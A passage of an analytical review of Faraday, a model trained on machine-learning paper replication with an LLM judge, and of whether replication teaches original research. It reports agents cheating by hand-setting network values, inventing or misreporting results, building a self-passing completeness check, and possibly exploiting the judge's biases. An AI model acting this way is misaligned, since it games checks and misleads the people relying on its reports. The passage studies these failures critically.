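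Claude had found real weaknesses. The prompt includes warnings to Codex against inventing results, testing a simplified stand-in for the method, or choosing a favourable stopping point. It also includes a complaint that agents ignore the time budget more than any other rule and submit with over 40 minutes left. These early submissions may explain much of Faraday's advantage in experimental effort. In the PaperBench experiments, o1's score nearly doubled when Starace and colleagues removed its option to stop early, and the same change might help Codex more than any instruction.

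The prompt also tells Codex to start by opening the reference figure, which the task deliberately hides from it. Claude probably got the idea from the comments of the judge, which does see the figure. A careful person could surely have written a better prompt, and the experiment used about 1,900 attempts, against nearly 53,000 for Faraday. Even so, the result makes it less likely that Faraday won merely by learning a few of the judge's preferences, because Claude could read the judge's comments and still couldn't use them to raise Codex's score.

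### What changed in the rollouts

The rollouts that Falck and colleagues read by hand show Faraday at its best and are not typical, but they make the scores easier to interpret.

In the task on precisely timed signals, the Codex baseline steered the network to the right curve after training had failed. Training also failed at first for Faraday, and its coding agent also tried to cheat, by setting the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped the agent and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. The same OpenAI model was probably behind both shortcuts, which makes this the clearest example of what a supervisor can add.

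Another task concerns Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and builds up a library of skills. The missing figure shows whether skills from earlier exploration help with new crafting tasks. Faraday ran an exploration phase, collected the skills and tried them on the new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude started with a library it had written itself, which included skills that solve the target tasks. Its agent could succeed without learning anything from exploration, so the attempt didn't test the paper's claim.

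The third example comes from the held-out set and involves less obvious corner-cutting. The original paper, on discovering new materials, reports that models predict the forces between atoms better when they train on more data. Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each amount of data and reported the variation, while the best Codex attempt ran it only once per amount. The figure also shows how a model fine-tuned on low-temperature data performs on high-temperature data. Codex generated both datasets with a function that has no temperature setting, so only the axis label distinguished them by temperature.

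A judge that looked only at the plots might have missed all of this. At least in these cases, the judge gave higher scores for better science, and a person who read the same rollouts agreed.

The claim that Faraday has "learned to value insights intrinsically" is much less convincing. Falck and colleagues chose nine held-out tasks at random, took Faraday's best attempt at each, and plotted its highest score so far against time. The line rises in steps, and they had Claude Opus 5 label each rise as an insight. But the highest score so far can only rise or stay level, for any agent. They would need the same plots for the untrained model and for Codex to show that training contributed to this pattern.

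### Longer experiments

Falck and colleagues used their eight full-scale tasks to test whether Faraday could handle longer experiments than those it had trained on. Three of the papers appeared after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the agents couldn't have memorized them. Faraday and Claude each attempted every figure once.

Faraday had the higher average score and won five of the eight, though nobody had validated the judge at this scale. The result is encouraging because Faraday had never been given more than an hour before, but two equally good agents would produce a result at least this favourable to Faraday about 36% of the time.

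### Whether the judge's verdict can be trusted

The judge that produced these scores also supplied the reward in training. Held-out tasks show that Faraday didn't just memorise its training papers, but they can't show whether it learned to exploit the judge's biases, which are the same on every task. If the judge slightly overrates thorough write-ups, for example, 53,000 training attempts could have taught Faraday to produce them, whereas Claude wasn't trained with this judge. Averaging the eight attempts doesn't remove such a bias, and a bias of a few points could account for the whole 6% lead over Claude.

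The judge runs on GPT-5.5, which is also Faraday's assistant and one of the models Faraday is compared with. If the judge prefers code in GPT-5.5's style, that might help Faraday against Claude, but it should help the Codex baseline at least as much.

Falck and colleagues also had 11 human experts rank the agents' attempts. The experts produced 41 rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by Codex at the same figure, without knowing which agent had made which attempt. They preferred Faraday to Claude in 80% of the rankings and to Codex in 88%. They placed it above both in 29 of the 41 (71%), compared with about a third expected by chance.

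But the experts only saw attempts where the judge had already put Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both rivals on its scale from 0 to 1. If the study had instead used attempts where the judge had put Claude 0.2 ahead, the experts would probably have preferred Claude in most of them. The study therefore tests the judge on easy cases. The judge passed, although the experts still disagreed with its first choice 29% of the time. Falck and colleagues say the study can't establish whether people prefer Faraday on average, which would require a larger sample of randomly chosen tasks.

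They also sent four sets of original authors a replication of one figure from their own paper. One author praised a "nice and clever toy task design", and another remark was that the agent's code followed an equation in the paper more closely (apparently than other code had). Others disliked convoluted code and a badly written passage on the training data. The most serious complaint was that "the problem selected is probably too easy". An agent that has to shrink an experiment can often get the expected result by choosing an easy version, and a judge without an author's knowledge of the field may not notice. The authors weren't comparing Faraday with its rivals, so their comments don't show which agent is best.

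A test with somebody else's judge would be more conclusive than any of this. Falck and colleagues haven't evaluated Faraday on PaperBench, whose tasks have a quite different format, but they hope that training on a wider range of tasks will make this possible. RECLAIM might be a better first test, because Salunkhe and colleagues have already tested the untrained Qwen3.6-27B on it, they accept any faithful route to the result, and their auditor runs on a model from Anthropic. Testing Qwen there with Codex's help, before and after Faraday's training, would show how much of the improvement remains under a different judge.

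Falck and colleagues also describe Faraday as a case of a weaker model successfully overseeing a stronger one, which interests safety researchers because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The timed-signals example partly supports this description, but Faraday learned what good work looks like from a judge that runs on GPT-5.5, the same model it supervises. People supervising a superhuman system would have no equally capable judge they could trust to teach them.

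### Other training on replication tasks

Inherent has published Faraday's prompts, its training settings and three sample rubrics, which is enough for another well-funded group to attempt something similar. Most other public work on training is about related tasks.

The closest work is *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026), which used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated laboratory tasks called replication worlds, rather than on machine-learning papers. In one training run, the model's success rate on held-out worlds rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast frontier model, reached at most 44.6% under the same token limits. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, where Flash could use up to 24,000 tokens per call, it scored 84.9% and the small model 60.5%. So the small model led only on the narrow task it was trained for, under tight token limits. Faraday's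 lead also comes mainly from tightly limited experiments, and its eight full-scale attempts are too few to show whether that lead would last.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, trained a model to train other models. They collected 350 complete attempts in which an agent had substantially improved a language model, and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to imitate them. Its score on PostTrainBench, which measures how much an agent can improve a model with limited resources, rose from 36.56 to 45.61. They then had GLM-5.3 assess each decision in the attempts and excluded the messages that contained bad ones, which raised the score to 48.24. Like Faraday's turn-level credit, this filtering addresses poor decisions within successful attempts. Here, though, most of the gain came from fine-tuning on the unfiltered attempts. The result is easier to trust than Faraday's because the score depends on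 how well the finished models perform.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes another way to avoid writing tasks by hand. A strong model invents machine-learning tasks from public datasets, tests them and discards the faulty ones. It then produces example attempts for other models to learn from. Such tasks are plentiful, but the agent has no paper to interpret and no earlier finding to compare its results with.

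Companies also sell ready-made training tasks. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* lists tasks in software engineering, office work, document reading and expert reasoning. It doesn't list paper replication, although one of its command-line examples is speeding up a training run. The examples in an overview by Epoch AI are even less like replication: imitations of Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal and Excel in which a program can check the final answer. Catalogues like these don't cover what vendors build to order, and the large AI companies rarely publish the tasks they train on, so private work on replication could be well ahead of Faraday.

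## Whether reproducing known results teaches an agent to produce new ones

Faraday improved at replication, as scored by its own judge, and the improvement extended to papers from fields outside its replication training. Falck and colleagues hope replication will also lead to new results, calling it "a stepping stone towards innovation". Unless they are right, a developer who wants an AI scientist has little reason to pay for 53,000 replication attempts.

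### What replication practises and what it leaves out

An agent that replicates the imagined paper on scrambled labels starts from a result that the researchers first had to find. They decided that wrong labels were worth a year of work, tried ideas that failed and dropped them, and had to work out whether a 15-point margin was a discovery or a bug when it first appeared.

| Part of original research | Practice that replication gives |
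|---|---|
| Filling in missing details | A lot, because papers leave out settings and steps |
| Finding out why code or training fails | A lot |
| Fitting an experiment to a small budget | A lot in Replica, less where the compute grant is generous |
| Checking whether a result is right | Some, with a published answer to compare against |
| Deciding what evidence would settle a question | Little, because the paper describes the experiment |
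| Recognising that a surprising result is real | Very little |
| Dropping an idea that doesn't work | None, if every paper in the training set is sound |
| Choosing a question worth answering | None |

Replication and original research also call for different reactions to a failed experiment. Suppose an idea has a probability $p$ of being right. If it is right, one decent attempt shows the effect with probability $a$. If it is wrong, the effect still appears by accident with probability $b$. After one failed attempt, the probability that the idea is right is

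$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-b)}.$$

Take $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.05$. A well-regarded published result might start at $p = 0.95$. One failure lowers that only to 92%, and three independent failures lower it to 83%, so the agent should assume that it has made a mistake and look for it. A new idea might start at $p = 0.2$. One failure lowers that to 14%, and three lower it to 6%, by which point most researchers would have abandoned the idea.

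An agent trained only on papers whose results hold up never gets a task where it should reject the claim. It could learn to keep adjusting an experiment until the expected curve appears. This habit often works in replication but produces false discoveries in original research.

### The case for transfer

Falck and colleagues argue by analogy with human apprentices, who are better prepared for original work once they have mastered replication. They describe replication as the first step in a curriculum of tasks that specify less and less. A programming exercise comes with tests, a replication task leaves out some of the settings, and a research project may also leave out the method and the question. On this view, the skill Faraday uses to fill a gap in a paper may be the one it would need to design its own experiments.

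Replica's tight budget strengthens the argument. An agent that can't fit the published experiment into an hour has to design a smaller one that the authors never ran and explain why it tests the same claim. The agent therefore practices experimental design, even though somebody else supplied the claim.

The apprenticeship of human researchers is limited evidence that replication teaches an agent to produce new results. A student who replicates a paper usually has a supervisor who can explain why the question mattered and what the authors tried first. Students also find out that some papers are wrong. And people who replicate well may become good researchers because they were already patient and careful, so their later success alone doesn't show that replication taught them anything.

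Falck and colleagues also draw on earlier reinforcement learning without language models, in which agents trained on a vast variety of tasks could adapt to new ones. Replica has 242 training tasks, all of which involve reproducing a figure from a machine-learning paper. The earlier work therefore supports building the much larger task set they want more than it supports expecting broad transfer from Faraday.

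### The altered papers

The only direct test of transfer so far uses the altered papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Falck and colleagues. They picked five papers at random from the training set and five from the held-out set, and Claude turned each paper into two tasks, one with a new dataset or environment and one with a new claim. Faraday and Codex attempted each of the 20 tasks eight times, and the usual judge gave Faraday a higher average score on 19. Falck and colleagues conclude that "in a weak sense" Faraday innovates better than a frontier model as well as replicating better.

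Two equally good agents would almost never produce a split of 19 to 1, so luck is a poor explanation. But this result isn't comparable with Faraday's 60% on ordinary held-out tasks, where Faraday had to beat both Claude and Codex to count as the winner, whereas here it had to beat only Codex, the weaker of the two.

The ten tasks with new datasets are close to ordinary replication. One tests whether Adam's bias correction, a standard adjustment early in training, still matters on images of clothing instead of handwritten digits. Another applies a physics-informed network to a wave equation instead of an equation that forms shocks. Researchers do useful work of this kind, and remembering the published figure helps less than it does in ordinary replication. But the agent still receives the method, the comparison and the expected answer. A win on these tasks is decent evidence that Faraday's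 replication skills transfer to new data.

The ten tasks with new claims are harder to interpret, because most of the claims are false if the original papers were right. The claims include that Adam doesn't need its bias correction, that a neural network summarises images no better than the standard linear method, and that a model of molecular energies never becomes more accurate than the usual approximations, however much data it gets.

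Two of the judge's five scores reward an agent for matching the invented figure and supporting the claim, even when an honest experiment would refute the claim. Here are made-up scores for two attempts at the altered Adam task. In one, the agent tests a wide range of settings and reports that training becomes unstable without the correction. In the other, the agent tests only mild settings, where the correction makes little difference, and reports that the paper was right.

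| | Refutes the claim | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the invented figure | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Support for the claim | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Faithful experiment | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Use of the budget | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Integrity | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.80** |

The agent that discovered something gets the lower score. The real scores might be closer, because Replica's rubrics for ordinary tasks give some credit to an agent that openly reports a result contradicting the paper. Faraday may have won several of these tasks by refuting the claim well or by finding a way to agree with it, and we can't tell which from an average score.

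Careless work can also appear to confirm a reversed claim. In several of these claims, a method fails, and a bug can make almost any method fail. An agent that trains the molecular model badly, for example, will get a curve close to the invented one without having tested the claim.

A high score from this judge can't show that an agent discovered something, because the judge measures closeness to an answer that Claude made up. A discovery has to be something that neither the paper nor the judge already contains. Falck and colleagues also caution that they never validated the judge on imagined tasks.

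The same attempts could provide much more evidence. Each agent made eight attempts per task, producing 80 write-ups on the changed claims. Someone could run the ten experiments carefully to establish which claims are true, then count how often each agent reached the right conclusion in its write-ups. If Faraday correctly rejected false claims more often than the untrained Qwen model did, that would be the first good evidence that replication training teaches an agent to rely on its own experiment over the paper.

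### What agents do with an open question

Other researchers have tested current agents on original research. None of these studies compares an agent before and after replication training, so they can't show whether such training helps. But the results can still show which parts of research agents get wrong, and whether replication gives any practice in those parts.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. (This is the study behind Buntz's report.) One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the data reaching a model that works with tables. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. Researchers who wrote the original submissions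 then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, compiled complete papers, and needed mostly logistical help from humans. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

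The agents ran into trouble when their first tests gave disappointing results. In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, using small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

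The formula above helps explain why the agents were wrong to treat a failed small test as decisive. If a test would reveal a correct idea only 10% of the time, failing it lowers the chance that the idea is correct from 20% to only 19%.

Replication training might help with part of this. Replica penalises agents for testing less than the budget allows, and Faraday's clearest gains were in carrying experiments further. An agent with that habit might have run larger tests before rejecting an approach. But it would still have had to decide which approach deserved the larger test and when to start again, and replication tasks come with both decisions already made.

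Another strength that Falck and colleagues highlight in Faraday may not need special training. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result. The Claude agent in charge, which they had specifically told to check, caught all five.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The task also required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing couldn't simply report that. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software and saw most of the same failures, although that agent overspent instead, using its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days. Newer models have since overtaken both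 of the models they tested.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those newer models on tasks that fall between replication and open research. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in physics, chemistry, materials science and computing. For each task, an agent received the original paper, its code and data, the direction to pursue and the conditions for success. It had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched it up to five times if it stopped before finishing.

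About half of the directions were exploratory questions that nobody had answered, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agent therefore had to choose the experiments, but the scientist had already chosen the question and judged it worth pursuing.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. In 114 of them the judge found at least one breach of the integrity rules, most often because the paper didn't match its code or its numbers contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the rest, passing every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and producing the only paper with all the required files and records. It was also the judge, which may have helped it.

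The total is zero partly because missing a single item fails the whole paper. With a threshold of 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' success conditions on 4 of its 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on 3.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the attempts to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was too easily satisfied with its own checks. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its launch script, and built a completeness check from that script, so the check passed with 41 of 41 runs. In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it.

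A replication agent can practise checking its finished work against the original plan, since the paper supplies the plan. Deciding what to do after an honest failure is much harder to practise through replication.

### Where rubrics stop matching experts

If a judge could score original research reliably, developers could train agents on it directly, without first training them on replication. Kirgis and colleagues found a hint that such a judge is possible. In about 15 rounds of review, the agents' own reviewing model never accepted a draft, and its reviews included many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

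Lee and colleagues tested their rubrics more thoroughly. They sent scientists anonymous papers in which three of the agents had followed up on the scientists' own papers, and asked whether each follow-up had achieved its goal, what its main weaknesses were, and whether it came close to the original in quality or impact. They then split the answers into separate criticisms and counted how many the rubric covered at all, and how many of those the judge and the scientist agreed on.

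| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed | Agreement as a share of all criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| Main weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 | 78% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 | 48% |

The judge was excellent at checking conditions a scientist had written beforehand but poor at judging the quality of the science. For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive, with high confidence, because it included comparisons.

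Even the 100% figure warrants some caution, because the comparison starts from the experts' criticisms. It can show faults that the judge missed, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge failed sound work.

An agent trained on such a reward would learn to satisfy the stated conditions, which would be useful because few of the 135 papers satisfied them. For quality and impact, however, the rubric and judge together captured fewer than half of the experts' criticisms, and a long training run would give the agent many chances to exploit what they missed.

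### Choosing the next experiment

Agents are improving quickly on scored research problems that someone else has defined. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the outcome, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing time for experiments to reach a certain score and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

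Frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Before that, they doubled every 14 months.

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents choose experiments badly, which may seem at odds with such fast progress. Part of the explanation may be that their study used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks also differ in an important way, because a model that sees a score after each experiment can tell whether its last idea was any good, while the agents in the two shadowed projects had no comparable feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they set out to measure only the experimental part.

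The rapid improvement also weakens the case that agents need replication to learn experimental judgement. Developers could have included replication in their unpublished training tasks, but these results give no evidence that they did.

TasteVal would suit Faraday unusually well, because both divide the work between a model that plans and a model that codes. Testing Qwen as the planner before and after its replication training would show whether the training improved how well it chooses experiments on problems with no paper to follow. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, so Inherent would need their cooperation.

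*rTaste* (2026) tested a kind of judgement closer to replication. An agent read a recent paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments, predicted their outcomes and chose among them. The researchers then compared its predictions with the results of every experiment, including those it didn't choose. Teams of agents didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent running the same model, and the agents were weaker at judging their proposals. This would be a natural next task for an agent like Faraday because it starts from a paper, as replication does, but the outcome is unknown until somebody runs the experiment. The predictions are also fairly easy to score afterwards.

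### Training on research plans

Replication skips the stage where a researcher decides what to try. Another line of work trains models on that stage alone. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted research goals from papers, along with rubrics for grading plans to reach those goals. They trained a model to write plans without carrying them out, using the rubric scores as the reward.

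Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, found that in datasets of this kind, a question can reveal its grading criteria if both come from the same passage. For example, if a question asks for a way to train on scrambled labels by estimating how many are wrong, and a criterion gives credit for estimating how many are wrong, a model could earn that credit by rewording the question. A language model they used to look for such criteria flagged 31% of the criteria in one dataset from Goel and colleagues' project and 34% in another.

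PaperGym draws each question only from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer only from the paper's method and experimental design. Each of its 20,000 questions comes with ten specific criteria, and the share of criteria that the question reveals falls to 3.7%.

Training uses the criteria twice. In the first stage, one copy of the model can read the rubric and another can't, and training pulls the second copy's word choices towards the first's. In the second stage, GRPO rewards complete plans with

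$$r = 0.7\,r_{\text{specific}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{general}},$$

where $r_{\text{specific}}$ is the share of the question's own criteria that the plan meets and $r_{\text{general}}$ covers general virtues such as completeness and soundness. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 18.7 to 24.5 out of 100 on the method it proposed and from 17.0 to 21.9 on its experimental design, using papers published after the training data ended.

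These are gains by the rubric's standard, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the training criteria and scored the tests. Nobody carried out the plans. The specific criteria also come largely from what one group of authors did, so a plan that solves the problem better could score badly, and the reward favours rediscovering the published method. A plan that reads well may also fail when someone carries it out. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which the apparent novelty of language models' ideas largely disappeared once people carried them out.

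A model trained to write research plans has to choose a method but never learns whether it works, while a replication agent sees its experiments fail but is given the method. A designer could combine the two kinds of training by giving the agent a paper's goal and background, hiding both the method and the figure, and having it plan and run its own experiment. The judge could still compare the agent's result with the published one. A later version could hide the finding too. This would put the curriculum that Falck and colleagues describe into practice, but with more hidden, the judge would have to accept many good answers that look nothing like the paper.

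### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether replication teaches discovery, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on different tasks and then give them all the same new research to do. A reasonable design would have four groups:

- copies trained on replication
- copies trained on engineering tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up a training run
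- copies trained on writing research plans
- the original model with no further training

The comparison with engineering tasks matters most because practice on any demanding task, with the same tools and coding assistant, might have produced much of Faraday's large improvement over the untrained Qwen model. The three trained groups would need equal computing, counting the coding assistant and the judge as well as the model. Each group would also need several separate training runs, because a single run could mislead. Two of the runs in Falck and colleagues' experiments collapsed.

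For the test, the researchers could borrow unpublished questions from working scientists, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Some questions should come with a promising idea that the scientists have already tried without success. An agent that learned from replication to keep going until the expected result appears would do badly on these, and one that learned to test thoroughly would do well. The agents should also be free to report that they found nothing.

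Experts would then compare the results without knowing how each agent was trained or which model was used. The experts should include people other than the original authors, who may favour their own approach. The judge that supplied the training reward should not take part in the scoring.

A smaller effect would require a larger study. If replication-trained agents had a true win rate of 70% against agents trained on engineering, about 47 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rate were 60%, it would take about 194. At up to $3,000 per attempt, model use for those two groups in the larger study would cost up to $1.2 million, not counting training, GPUs or experts. A university consortium could afford the study if it used smaller questions with budgets of a few hundred dollars, but these would reveal less about projects that last for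 weeks.

An independent team should also retest each agent's main finding on fresh data, because an agent that has learned to write convincing papers could win the experts' blind comparison with false results.
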